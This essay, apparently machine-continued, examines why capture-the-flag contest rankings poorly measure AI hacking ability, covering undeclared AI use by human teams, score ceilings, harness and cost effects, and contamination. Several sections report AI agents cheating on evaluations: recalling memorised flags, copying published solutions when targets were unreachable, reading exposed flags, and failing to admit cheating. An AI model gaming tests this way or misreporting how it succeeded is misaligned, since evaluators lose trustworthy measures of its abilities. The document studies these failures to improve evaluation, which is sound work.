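Until 2025, readers could mostly assume that the human teams on a scoreboard had done the reasoning themselves. In *The CTF scene is dead*, kabir (2026), who played for a leading international team, dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It became easy to start one agent per challenge, let them run for an hour and have people work on whatever was left. Like Include Security's author at BSidesSF, kabir thinks that automation and money now count for a lot.

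Contest organisers have published numbers that support these two players' opinion. In 2026, RITSEC CTF, a university contest, banned the use of language models to solve challenges and tried to enforce the ban. The lead challenge designer, sylvie (2026), reports that the organisers disqualified over 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 competing teams that were then in the top 50 of CTFtime's world ranking. Most of the disqualified teams gave themselves away by submitting plausible but wrong flags that a model had made up, which nobody who had worked through the challenge would submit.

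The organisers checked only the upper part of the scoreboard, so the total is probably an undercount. They may also have made mistakes, although they reversed only one decision after roughly 20 appeals. Not everyone on a disqualified team necessarily used AI, since in some cases one or two members had used it and lied to their teammates. Even so, if most of the best-known teams used AI in a contest that forbade it, they probably also use it where the rules allow it.

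According to sylvie, two of the disqualified teams appeared to be run by staff of the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai. Undeclared AI entries like these are counted as human teams when another AI's percentile is calculated.

At BYUCTF, another university contest with an AI ban, the organisers had to disqualify 65 teams to get a top ten that they considered clean. camel4 (2026) reports in *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* that they disqualified all of the top 21 teams, so the eventual winner had originally been 22nd and the tenth-place team 75th. AI use was only one of the reasons. The most common offence the organisers detected was registering a second team to get around limits on the number of guesses, so a count of registered teams includes some people twice.

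Players seem fairly relaxed about AI. In a poll described in cryptax's *CTFs and AI*, about 80% saw no problem with using it on challenges. But kabir says that many strong teams now play with fewer people or have stopped playing, because they no longer enjoy it. Human teams may therefore be gaining strength from AI while losing some of their best players.

### Bans and separate divisions

Organisers have tried several ways to preserve competition between human teams. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they made little use of language models and ranked those teams on a separate scoreboard with no prizes. UMass CTF's "Old Fashioned" Division banned agents that solve a challenge without meaningful human involvement, but the event's regular division allowed them. Both restricted categories relied on teams to be honest, and a team that made some use of a chatbot could qualify for either, so the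 names of such divisions can mislead.

LakeCTF's rule is stricter. *The no-LLM policy* prohibits all generative AI, including browser chatbots and code completion, except for translation software. The organisers chose a total ban because everyone would understand it, and because a rule allowing only free models would stop working once free models improved. They say they won't enforce the ban, since players use their own computers and could run a model on them. Instead they rely on trust, as they do for the rule against sharing flags.

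The 2026 LakeCTF final banned AI and probably had one of the human fields with the least AI help that year, since all 80 players were in one place for eight hours. EPFL reports that the players liked the ban, and one of the founders said it made differences in skill between teams visible again. However, the ban also excluded AI entrants, so the final has no AI results to compare with the human baseline.

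### Why a better AI can get a worse rank

Once human teams use AI, the rank of an AI competing alone no longer reflects its ability. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent solves 12 of 20 challenges in the first year and ten of the 100 human teams solve more, so it places 11th. A year later, its successor solves 16 of 20 equally hard challenges. By then, 40 of the human teams use an equally good agent to solve the same 16, and each team's members solve at least one more by hand. The new agent places 41st, 30 places lower than its predecessor, even though it solves a third more challenges.

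In the second year, an agent's rank mainly shows how many teams have people who can improve on an agent's work. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how the agent compares with people. Even as the agent becomes more capable, it will keep losing to teams that pair the same agent with a competent person, until the person has nothing left to add.

Human teams in Codegate's general final seem to have used AI too. 유 reported that combining several AI models was decisive for victory, whereas the KAIST entrant worked without human intervention. 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"* reports that the entrant was in 18th place an hour after the start and in seventh three hours later. It finished 18th. Seventh place may overstate how well it was doing, because an organiser said that many teams had solved challenges and were holding their answers back to check them. The final ranking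 compares one autonomous system with teams of up to four skilled people and, apparently, their AI models. It suggests that those people, or their choice of models, still added a good deal in July 2026, but it can't show that the entrant would have lost to the same people without AI.

It was also the entrant's first appearance, so there is no earlier rank from which to measure a decline. If KAIST enters again, a change in rank won't by itself show that the system has got better or worse. It could place higher because the strongest human teams stayed away or because the organisers disqualified some of them. The number of challenges solved is a better guide to change over time, if their difficulty stays about the same.

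### What a clean baseline would now need

A clean comparison would need three groups working on the same challenges: people without AI, people with AI, and AI without people. Comparing AI alone with people alone shows whether AI could replace them, and comparing people with and without AI shows how much it helps them. The second comparison matters if one is worried about attackers who will use every tool they can get. In 2026, a scoreboard usually mixes all three groups and labels only one or two.

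Organisers would have to supervise the group without AI. In *Chain of Thought F's everybody*, Apvrille and Cauquil list options such as watching participants' screens, blocking traffic to AI services and even holding the contest in a Faraday cage, a room that keeps out radio signals. They note that all of these have limitations. Blocking AI services, for instance, doesn't stop players from running a model on their own laptops. Holding the event in person on computers that the organisers supply would solve most of these problems, but players would lose their usual tools, and their scores might then understate their skill. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a general version of this concern, that differences in how people and machines take a test can hide what either can do.

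It is difficult to give competitors who use AI comparable tools. A South Korean government contest that ended in December 2026 partly addressed this. 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, reports that the final, with 40 teams of four, used four Korean-developed models and required participants to build their own agents for one task. If every team has the same models, score differences depend more on the people and what they build, and less on their budgets.

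Organisers would also need to establish how skilled the participants are, and contest records have become less useful for this. According to the survey of penetration testing, a good result with AI assistance doesn't show that the person has developed the skill independently. Someone who placed well in open contests in 2026 might be an expert or good at running agents. Work experience or a supervised test beforehand would be better evidence of skill. Paying participants for their time and recording the hours they play would also help, because effort in open contests depends on enthusiasm.

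A cheaper option is to use scoreboards from before AI became common. The people on them competed without AI help, and the best contests attracted the best players in the world. An evaluator could run a current agent on the old challenges and see where its score would have placed it. But players have since published solutions to many of those challenges, so the agent may have read them.

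## How contest challenges are chosen

A placement also depends on who wrote the challenges and what they were trying to achieve. According to 김, the security company ENKI WhiteHat wrote every challenge for Codegate 2026. Georgia Tech reports that the group behind the 2026 DEF CON final had won the contest in each of the previous four years. At RITSEC CTF, sylvie alone wrote 12 of the 36 challenges.

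People who write contest challenges mostly want to give players an interesting problem and find out which team is best. They have no reason to cover every category, or to include each kind of problem as often as it comes up outside contests. But anyone who cites a contest placement as evidence of general hacking ability is assuming that the challenges were a fair sample of hacking problems.

### Two contests a week apart

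Petrov and Volkov designed AI vs. Humans to be easy for AI teams to enter. It had only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could solve offline, which left out web exploitation, forensics and binary exploitation. Leaving out binary exploitation probably raised the agents' scores, since Shapira describes it as consistently the hardest category for the ten models in a 2026 test.

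To set the difficulty, Palisade had tested its React&Plan agent on older challenges of a similar style. Palisade wanted the agent to solve about half of the 20 challenges, but React&Plan solved 14, so they were too easy even for that agent.

A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was again the best agent, but its share of challenges solved fell from 95% to 32%. The 62 challenges covered more subjects, and about two-thirds required interaction with a remote machine. This wider mix can explain at most part of the drop.

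Palisade's own agents did badly at Cyber Apocalypse partly because their harness couldn't interact with remote machines, which about 41 of the 62 challenges required. One of these agents, built on the coding tool Claude Code, had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but solved only five in this one. At its earlier rate it would have solved about 59, and failing every remote challenge would explain about 39 of the 54 missing solves. The agent also did worse on the 21 or so challenges it could attempt offline, solving a quarter of them at most. Those challenges may have been harder or from unfamiliar categories, or Palisade may have put less effort into the second contest.

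A different explanation applies to CAI, whose percentage fell partly because the second contest had three times as many challenges. It solved about the same number in each contest, in three hours both times. CAI had nearly run out of challenges in the first contest and stopped early in the second, so neither total shows how many it could have solved.

Cyber Apocalypse also had fewer AI agents than AI vs. Humans, four instead of seven, and all four came from CAI's developers or Palisade. Four agents had solved 19 challenges in AI vs. Humans, but two of them, including Anthropic's Claude, did not compete in Cyber Apocalypse. If either had competed and outscored the other agents, the best AI score would have been higher on the same challenges.

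The two contests show that a top-5% placement on 20 offline puzzles was a poor guide to performance on a broader set of challenges. They don't measure the effect of the task mix, which would require running the same agents, with the same time and harness, on both sets.

### Claude's 2025 contests, from easy to hard

Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) gives results from contests of very different difficulty. Besides AI vs. Humans, Claude entered four Jeopardy-style contests between March and June of that year:

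| Contest | Main participants | Challenges Claude solved | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, March | School pupils | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Airbnb, June | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Experts | None | Level with about 70% of teams |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Experts | None | No points |

The share of challenges Claude solves falls from 78% to 50% to zero as the contests get harder. The human teams also get stronger, but that alone can't explain the drop, because the number of challenges Claude solves doesn't depend on who else is playing. The Airbnb result shows the same pattern within one contest. Claude solved 13 of its 15 challenges in the first hour, and by then had presumably finished most of those within its reach.

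In early 2025, a challenge's difficulty for people was also a reasonable guide to its difficulty for Claude. In AI vs. Humans, the only challenge that Claude and every other AI team failed was the one that the fewest human teams solved (about 14%).

Anthropic published the zeros alongside the better results, so the series is more informative than any single placement. Developers choose which contests to enter and which results to announce, and a company with the same record could truthfully have advertised only "top 3%".

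The remaining two contests tested defence. Claude came tenth of 28 teams in a regional qualifier of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in February, and sixth of nine in the regional contest in March. These placements are harder to interpret because Claude did not face quite the same tasks as its opponents. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. In the regional contest, the human teams had to defend physical equipment such as vulnerable security cameras, but Claude didn't, because recreating their exact set-up for it wasn't feasible.

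The defensive contests tested whether an agent can keep working sensibly for many hours, which a board of short puzzles mostly doesn't test. During one qualifier, Claude stopped doing useful work and began writing philosophical reflections about its network, including the line "Security is the absence of possibility". Anthropic still doesn't entirely understand why. An agent that solves each puzzle in ten minutes might never run long enough to fail this way.

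### Results since then

All of those scores are now out of date. In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of records from picoCTF, a contest run by their university, Carnegie Mellon. In 2025, 1,500 points separated the first team from the fiftieth. In 2026, every team in the top 50 solved every challenge. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five.

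The records don't directly show which tools these teams used, so AI's role is an inference. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, and it is hard to think of another change that would be as sudden. The result doesn't give a score for an AI playing alone, but any agent that solved everything would have tied with at least 50 teams.

AI agents working alone have solved most or all of the challenges at some easier contests. Veria Labs' agent solved all 52 at BSidesSF, which Include Security rates as easy to medium. Orange and Wu (2026) report in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that their agents ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF and solved 40 of 44. In November 2025, 0ca's agent, which was supervised, found 38 of the 45 flags at NeuroGrid, a contest with 36 challenges across four levels of difficulty, some with more than one flag.

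Expert contests have produced less evidence. According to Include Security, players at the DEF CON final in August 2025 solved two challenges with major help from language models, but the models weren't particularly useful for the rest. By December, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another expert contest, on their own. In April 2026, the company judged that AI alone still couldn't solve most challenges at either contest, but stronger models have come out since.

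The best later result for an AI working alone against experts is probably the KAIST entry at Codegate in July 2026. Its opponents in the general final included Blue Water, which won the DEF CON final a month later. The agent had 750 points after an hour, according to 김, and finished 18th of 21. Claude had scored nothing in either expert contest the year before, but the challenges were different, so these results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

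Results from DEF CON's 2026 contests can't be compared cleanly with Claude's zero, because the qualifier's rules allowed AI-assisted work as long as people led it. CloudLabs UFSCar, whose joint Brazilian team finished 28th of 686 with 20 solves, describes a challenge that consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with network traffic. Many people typed out the strips by hand. One of them realised that an error-checking number in the traffic could help to recover a missing password-like code, and another had an AI agent work out the exact message time needed for the calculation. The solve counts towards the team's score, but nobody can say how much the AI contributed to it.

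The final in August was an attack-defence contest. Georgia Tech's announcement lists challenges involving a programming language made of bird emoji, a custom computer architecture and the 1994 Netscape Navigator browser. It names no AI entrant and does not discuss AI use, so the final is not evidence for or against AI capability at that level.

### Ceilings and floors

A fixed set of challenges can measure differences in ability only over a limited range. Two agents that solve every challenge get the same score, even if one could have solved much harder ones, and so do two agents that solve none, even if one came close. Test designers call these limits the ceiling and the floor.

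A simple model of test scores shows how quickly a board loses its sensitivity. Give the agent a skill s and each challenge a difficulty d, on the same scale, and let

probability of a solve = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − s))

On a board of 20 equally hard challenges, an agent whose skill equals the difficulty solves 10 on average, and one more unit of skill raises that to between 14 and 15. The same improvement adds only about 0.6 of a solve for an agent that starts at 19. An agent with a 1% chance on each challenge goes from an average of 0.2 solves to 0.5, so it will still usually score zero. Real challenges vary in difficulty, which widens the range of skill over which improvement clearly changes the score, but the score still changes little for agents that solve almost all or almost none of the challenges.

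A board is about five times as sensitive to small differences in skill at 50% as at 95%, where four agents finished, so Palisade's target of 50% was sensible.

When many teams solve nearly every challenge, a few challenges also decide a team's placement. At BearcatCTF, Orange and Wu's agents missed four of the 44 challenges and came 20th of 362 teams, in the top 6%. Claude missed nine of 41 at picoCTF and still placed in the top 3%, presumably because a smaller share of the teams there came close to solving everything.

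In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Michael Debono (2026) of the security company OtterSec argues that the order of teams near the maximum score has become "essentially a fluke". He says that one team may finish ahead because its model happened to take the right steps, or because it could afford to run the model for longer. His claim is probably too strong for BSidesSF, where the leading teams had built good automation, but it applies to any single challenge that an agent solves only on some attempts.

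A flag earns no partial credit, so an agent that completes most of a challenge gets the same zero as one that never understood it. Claude's zeros at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier show that it could not finish even the easiest challenges in either contest, but not how close it came. A much better model might also have scored zero.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by awarding credit for intermediate steps, as Cybench does with its 40 challenges from four professional-level contests. The challenges vary widely in difficulty, and the hardest took a human team nearly 25 hours. Shapira says that the first agents tested could complete only the challenges that people had solved fairly quickly. By August 2026, Meta had reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model solved 92.9% of the set on single attempts. Some of the rise may be due to solutions being public, but Cybench now has little room to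 measure further progress.

Researchers can also estimate how difficult a challenge an AI can solve. Cyber Apocalypse was hard enough for Petrov and Volkov to calculate the agents' time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They timed people from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag. The agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took the median participant about an hour. The AI vs. Humans contest could not have provided a useful estimate because the better agents failed only one or two of its challenges.

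The estimate applies to the challenges in that contest, with their particular mix of categories. But unlike a percentile, it can be compared with an estimate from a harder contest if the people timed in both have similar skill.

### Challenges written with AI in mind

Challenge authors now try to predict what the next model will be unable to solve. Include Security asked players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, which challenges language models still struggle with. They mentioned problems in symmetric cryptography, where there are fewer published solutions, and problems that depend on the internals of poorly documented software. The latter are even harder for models if the documentation contradicts the source code.

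They also mentioned "guessy" challenges, where the solver has to guess what the author had in mind. CloudLabs UFSCar describes what seems to be one from the 2026 DEF CON qualifier, a radio recording supposedly from devices that students use to answer questions in class. The team correctly isolated the 68 short tones and looked for student numbers and answers. When people ran out of ideas, agents tried many more ways to decode the tones and also failed. The solution was to convert each tone directly into a text character and discard everything except lowercase letters and underscores. The people and the agents didn't lack skill with radio signals, so their failure is weak evidence about that skill.

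Deliberately excluding challenges that AI can solve can make an AI's score almost meaningless as a measure of general ability. If an organiser discards every draft that a current model can solve, that model will score zero in the contest, whether it solved 5% of the drafts or 95%. The score would reflect the organiser's filter, even if the contest is excellent for people.

Scoring can add to the effect of challenge selection. According to Debono, KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have used steeper point values, so that one challenge solved by people could decide the contest even if AI solved all the others. An agent's rank in such a contest depends heavily on the challenges their authors expected it to fail.

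RITSEC's organisers, by contrast, included several challenges, written by sylvie, that should take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. They were meant to catch teams that broke the contest's AI ban. One hid a simulated computer processor inside the styling code of a web page. Another needed a shortcut from number theory to avoid calculating impossibly large numbers. Many teams solved the first of these within ten minutes, which the organisers treated as a reason to look more closely. An AI entrant ranked by speed on challenges like these would look better than on an ordinary set.

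Other organisers have added subjects that older contests didn't have. In March, the University of California, Santa Barbara ran a contest whose high-school division had 39 challenges, 16 of which were "agentic", a new type concerned with AI agents and security (UCSB, 2026). Because these made up about two-fifths of the challenges, a school team's score can't be compared directly with one from the previous year.

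Debono doubts that authors can stay ahead of the models by writing harder puzzles. In one of the cases described, an author spends months on a challenge, and a model released the day before the contest solves it on the first attempt. OtterSec has committed $100,000 to new formats, and Debono ran an example in June 2026. Teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write cheating programs to play against other teams' programs. Scores depended on how well each program did, so no team could reach a maximum and stop.

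This removes the ceiling, but Debono admits that it isn't clear how to do the same for cryptography, web or binary exploitation. A board of such games would therefore cover fewer of the usual skills. An AI's score would also depend on the quality of its opponents, so an unchanged agent could win one year and lose the next.

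## Whether the challenges were new to the AI

Even a well-chosen set of challenges is a poor test of skill if the AI already has the answers. The scoreboard doesn't show this, because a correct flag earns the same points however the team got it. "Contamination" can mean several ways of getting a flag without the skill the challenge was meant to test, and a live contest prevents only some of them.

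### Recall, lookup, near copies and shortcuts

An AI may solve a challenge by recalling a solution from its training data. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues ran six models on 240 challenges from four public sets and examined the record of each run. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it needed to analyse, but wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

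An AI may also look up the solution during the test. In another of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it had to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution, which contained the flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that lookup can happen even if the challenge is newer than the model. A developer can therefore rule out recall by comparing dates, but must know what the agent did online to rule out lookup.

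A near copy is a new challenge that closely resembles an old one, so an AI that knows the old solution only has to adapt it. Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent near copies, as Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination*. For example, a challenge's author may have started from a public report of a software flaw that the model may also have read. Human players also benefit from experience with similar challenges, so an AI's familiarity with common types of challenge is a weaker objection to its rank than knowledge of the answer.

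A shortcut is a way to get the flag without using the skill being tested, for instance by reading a flag that the organisers accidentally left where anyone could see it. The agent needs no earlier knowledge to take a shortcut, so using a brand-new challenge does not prevent one. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman count both lookup and shortcuts as cheating when they exploit a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it.

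### What a live contest prevents

Live contests are the strongest defence against an AI recalling a solution from training or looking it up online. If the organisers write a challenge shortly before the contest and release it only when the contest starts, no model has trained on the solution and nobody has posted it. In this respect, a contest ranking is better evidence of capability than a score on a public benchmark such as Cybench.

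The defence depends on the challenges really being new. Organisers who are short of time may reuse an old challenge with different names and a new story, and the disguise probably wouldn't make the challenge much harder for an AI. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, took 16 Python challenges that strong models could already solve and generated 23 disguised versions of each, all with the original weakness. Adding one kind of useless code, with or without renaming everything in the original program, left the success rate between 81% and 96%. Combining several kinds lowered it to between 56% and 64%, and using a tool that scrambles the whole program lowered it to between 23% and 29%.

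These results also suggest that the agents were working from the code rather than simply recalling flags, at least on these fairly easy challenges. A model that had memorised a flag wouldn't need to read the program, so scrambling the code shouldn't have hurt its performance. The agents may still have remembered the method of attack, since the same method worked on every version.

Long contests give solutions time to spread. Players discuss challenges, organisers release hints, and somebody may post a write-up before the end. A team that enters late can use all of this. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that when CAI joined Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64, each of the top three teams already had at least 93% of the maximum score. Other players had therefore solved nearly everything. CAI had an opportunity to find their solutions, but this isn't evidence that it copied any. A log of the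 agent's web requests could settle whether it did.

### The same agents on old and new challenges

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, measured how much difference new challenges make. They combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two harnesses and entered the resulting six agents in five online contests in July and August 2025. They ran the same agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public set drawn from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Each agent had three attempts at every challenge, at up to about $3 each.

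The researchers ran all six agents under a single team account, because registering them as six teams would have distorted the contests' scoreboards. A program between the agents and the contest showed each agent only its own progress. It passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge and checked later ones itself, so the contest never counted a challenge as solved more than once.

The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges on average, but only 6.3% of the live ones. Every agent scored at least twice as high on the old set. But the numbers of solves were small. Based on the percentages, each agent solved nine to 17 of about 176 live challenges.

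The drop has at least two possible causes, contamination of the old set and greater difficulty in the live contests. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using CTFtime's contest weights, which players treat as a rough guide. The average weight was 31.6 for the old contests and 39.6 for the live ones, so the live challenges were probably somewhat harder. UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, with weights of 69 and 55, account for the higher average, and five of the six agents failed to score at SekaiCTF. The other three live contests had weights of about 25, so if the comparison left out the two hard ones, any remaining drop would be harder to attribute to difficulty.

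Lee and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the two causes, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. They told two agents, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the D-CIPHER harness, not to use any knowledge from training and to rely on their own reasoning. The agents' average on the old set fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The same two agents had averaged 5.4% in the live contests, so the instruction removed 3.9 points of the 8.2-point gap between old and live challenges, a little under half.

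Recall would explain about half of the gap if the instruction removed the effect of recall and nothing else, which is a big assumption. A model may not be able to tell what it remembers from what it works out, so some recall may remain. The instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using general security knowledge, which any competitor needs. The drop was 14 solves out of 360, so chance could explain part of it. Half is a reasonable guess, but the true share could be much smaller or larger.

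The three models ranked in the same order on the old and live challenges. Old challenges may therefore still be useful for comparing models, even when the scores overstate the models' ability.

Looking up solutions had a larger effect than the estimated effect of recall. When Lee and colleagues gave the D-CIPHER harness web search, its average on the old set across the three models rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or from 68 solves to 130. The agent used a published solution in 71 logged cases and copied the flag directly in 63 of them, enough to explain all 62 additional solves. The researchers had told the agent to begin with a search, which they defend as normal practice among human players. In a live contest, the same search would find techniques but ideally no answers.

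### Solutions that were never public

Two other comparisons found little sign that published solutions raise scores. *AICrypto* (2025) covers 150 cryptography challenges, 85 of which have official solutions online. Models tended to do worse on those 85 than on the other 65. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests the separate stages of a security assessment, found that models did not consistently do better on flaws that became public before their training data ended.

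Both results suggest that AI scores don't come mostly from memory, but memory could still have a moderate effect. Organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, which would hide any benefit from having seen the solutions. Players may also have posted their own solutions to some of the 65 challenges that have no official ones. The comparison in *PentestEval* has a similar problem, because flaws from different periods may differ in difficulty.

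A stricter test uses flaws whose solutions nobody has published. In October 2026, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* reported results from five such software environments. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched during the tests. The researchers built the fifth themselves. Seven AI systems tried to exploit the flaws, sometimes with hints about where to look in the source code. Automatic graders gave partial credit between 0 and 1.

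Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.60. Three Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3, scored between 0.52 and 0.59, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.04. The better systems could therefore make substantial progress on flaws with no public solution to recall or look up. Unequal access to published answers also can't explain the wide spread in scores, which may partly reflect differences in the systems' harnesses and providers' settings.

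The same researchers tested three other systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how programs handle memory. GPT-5.5 exploited 96% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 80% and GPT-5.3-Codex 77%. These percentages look much better than the scores on the nonpublic flaws, but the researchers say the comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure because the two parts of the study used different systems, tasks and scoring rules. They also warn that a model's training data may have included information about a flaw even if no solution was public.

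### When only the flag counts

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Before AISI publishes a result, its staff read the records of the runs to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated it. Contest scoreboards normally have no such step, so an agent that gets a correct flag by cheating receives full points and rises in rank. The developers can't find out by asking the agent, because AISI found that models don't reliably admit to cheating.

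Milner and colleagues' study gives an idea of how many flags might need a second look. Their agents produced 1,056 correct flags. With the help of AI judges and human reviewers, the researchers classified how the agents had obtained each one:

| How the agent got the flag | Share of correct flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack, and the record shows it | 72.9% |
| It worked the flag out by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
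| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the last group, 151 flags, were exposed, so the agent could read them without an attack. Only 17 flags came from recall or lookup. But this count misses cases where an agent remembers the method from a write-up and then carries out the attack, because the record would look like an honest solve. The 17 are therefore a minimum for contamination, and they don't necessarily contradict the much larger effect that Lee and colleagues found for recall.

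These figures don't apply directly to live contests. In the two runs described earlier, the agent couldn't reach the program or website it had to work on, so an honest solve was impossible. In a live contest, human players would probably have complained within minutes and the organisers would have fixed the fault. An exposed flag is also available to every team, so it may raise human scores as well as the AI's. The effect on rank depends on who notices the flag first, and an agent that routinely inspects every file might have an advantage.

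Counting only flags backed by a recorded attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed their order, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean no change. Shortcuts can therefore affect how entrants rank as well as their scores. Lee and colleagues found a stable order, but they compared only three models.

However, an AI that cheats to get a flag may still be able to get it honestly. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models web access and 23 Cybench challenges, and found cheating in 37% of the successful runs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 challenges, 11 of them with cheating. When the researchers told it not to cheat, it solved 20 honestly. Counting only its honest solves in the first condition would have given it a score of eight, far below what it could do. Each condition had only one run per challenge,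 but across the 21 models with usable results in both conditions, honest solves rose from 130 without the instruction to 174 with it.

It is also sometimes unclear what should count as a shortcut. Contest players often solve a challenge in a way its author didn't expect, and they get full credit because finding an overlooked weakness is a hacking skill. Real attackers don't have to follow an intended route either, and would use a password left in the open. An unexpected solution is misleading evidence mainly when it depends on something that exists only because of the contest, such as a published write-up or a mistake in how the organisers set up the challenge.

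Organisers can check whether a challenge was new to the AI if they collect more than the flag. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a series of contests in which teams used language models and had to submit conversation logs, records of the agents' actions, code and an explanation of how they found each flag. Reviewers looked for flags copied from online write-ups or from the challenge's own data, and they excluded from their analysis correct flags that had no supporting steps. Reading such logs takes time, but a developer that wants to publicise a placement could release the logs for its own entry without being asked.

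## What is entered: model, tools, money and human help

An AI's placement depends on the whole system entered, including the model, the harness, how many copies of the agent run at once, how many attempts it gets at each challenge, how much its owners spend and how much people help. The fifth premise is that an attacker would have the same system.

### How much people help

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* sorts contest entries by who makes the decisions. In an autonomous entry, people may start, stop and watch the agent, but don't change its prompts or type commands while it works. In a human-in-the-loop entry, a person steers a model through conversation and runs the tools. A hybrid entry combines the two, and the team must document which steps the agent took and which a person took.

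In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days for 16 challenges. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7, the two autonomous teams 5.5, and the three hybrid teams 7.7. The autonomous and hybrid groups are too small for a firm conclusion, and teams that could build an agent were probably already more skilled.

Most contests don't check how autonomous an entry is, and developers use the word "autonomous" loosely. *STRIATUM-CTF* describes an autonomous system, but in its laboratory tests an operator interrupted the model about every ten minutes and told it to continue. The operator gave no hints, so the help was small, but the agent wasn't quite unattended. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI gets through whole contests automatically "with humans teleoperating", which makes it hard to tell how much the humans contributed to its ranks.

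### Twelve AI entries in one campus contest

The best evidence on how much each part matters comes from Tang and colleagues at William & Mary and IBM. They ran 12 AI entries on the 17 new challenges from their 24-hour campus contest, pairing each of four harnesses with each of three Claude models. The harnesses were Claude Code, a proprietary agent that had done well at NeuroGrid, and two research agents built for CTFs, one from New York University (NYU) and one from the Cybench project. Each entry had up to three attempts at every challenge, with a spending cap that rose each time, from $3 to $5 to $10 for Sonnet 4.5.

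| Harness | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU agent | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Cybench agent | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

The number of solves ranged from three to 12 both across harnesses with Sonnet 4.5 and across models with the proprietary harness. Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, got no more than three solves with any harness, so a good harness helps much more when the model is strong enough to use it.

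The two harnesses built for CTFs did worst. Tang and colleagues think these harnesses' tools were too restrictive. The NYU agent, for example, had a network tool that couldn't hold an interactive session with a website, and it failed both web challenges with every model. Claude Code and the proprietary agent could run ordinary commands and install whatever they needed.

The harnesses weren't tested under identical conditions. The proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves on a 64-core server, while the other agents ran on much smaller machines. For Claude Code, the researchers tried six prompts and reported the best. These differences may explain some of the fourfold gap in solves, but probably not most of it.

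The best entry, the proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard. It ran for roughly four hours and cost $96.32 in model fees (the paper also gives $95.32). Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, tying the human team in third place.

The human teams were mostly undergraduates, and many of them had AI help. The researchers gave the 41 of 95 competitors who joined their study a chat assistant with the same three Claude models. These competitors most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested and typically returned the output 23 seconds later. The challenge author reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

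A team working like this is similar to an AI agent with a slow harness. Second place therefore shows that an agent with a good harness beat most students using the same models by hand. It doesn't show how the agent would have done against students without AI, or against experts with it.

Tang and colleagues also report that agents did better than people in cryptography and worse in reverse engineering, by 10.47 percentage points in each case. But these figures are sums of the differences on three challenges, and the average difference is only about 3.5 points. In reverse engineering, the average solve rate was 20% for human teams and 17% for AI entries, a difference of little more than one solve across all 12 entries.

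The AI average also includes Haiku 3.5, which solved no reverse engineering challenges with any harness. The two best AI entries each solved two of the three, and the solve rates imply that at most 30% of human teams did as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that people are better at reverse engineering than a good agent. The gaps were larger in forensics and web exploitation, where the AI average was higher by 11 and 14 points.

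### What a few hints added

The researchers then asked the proprietary agent's developers to run it again on the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and helping. It solved two more, raising its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest.

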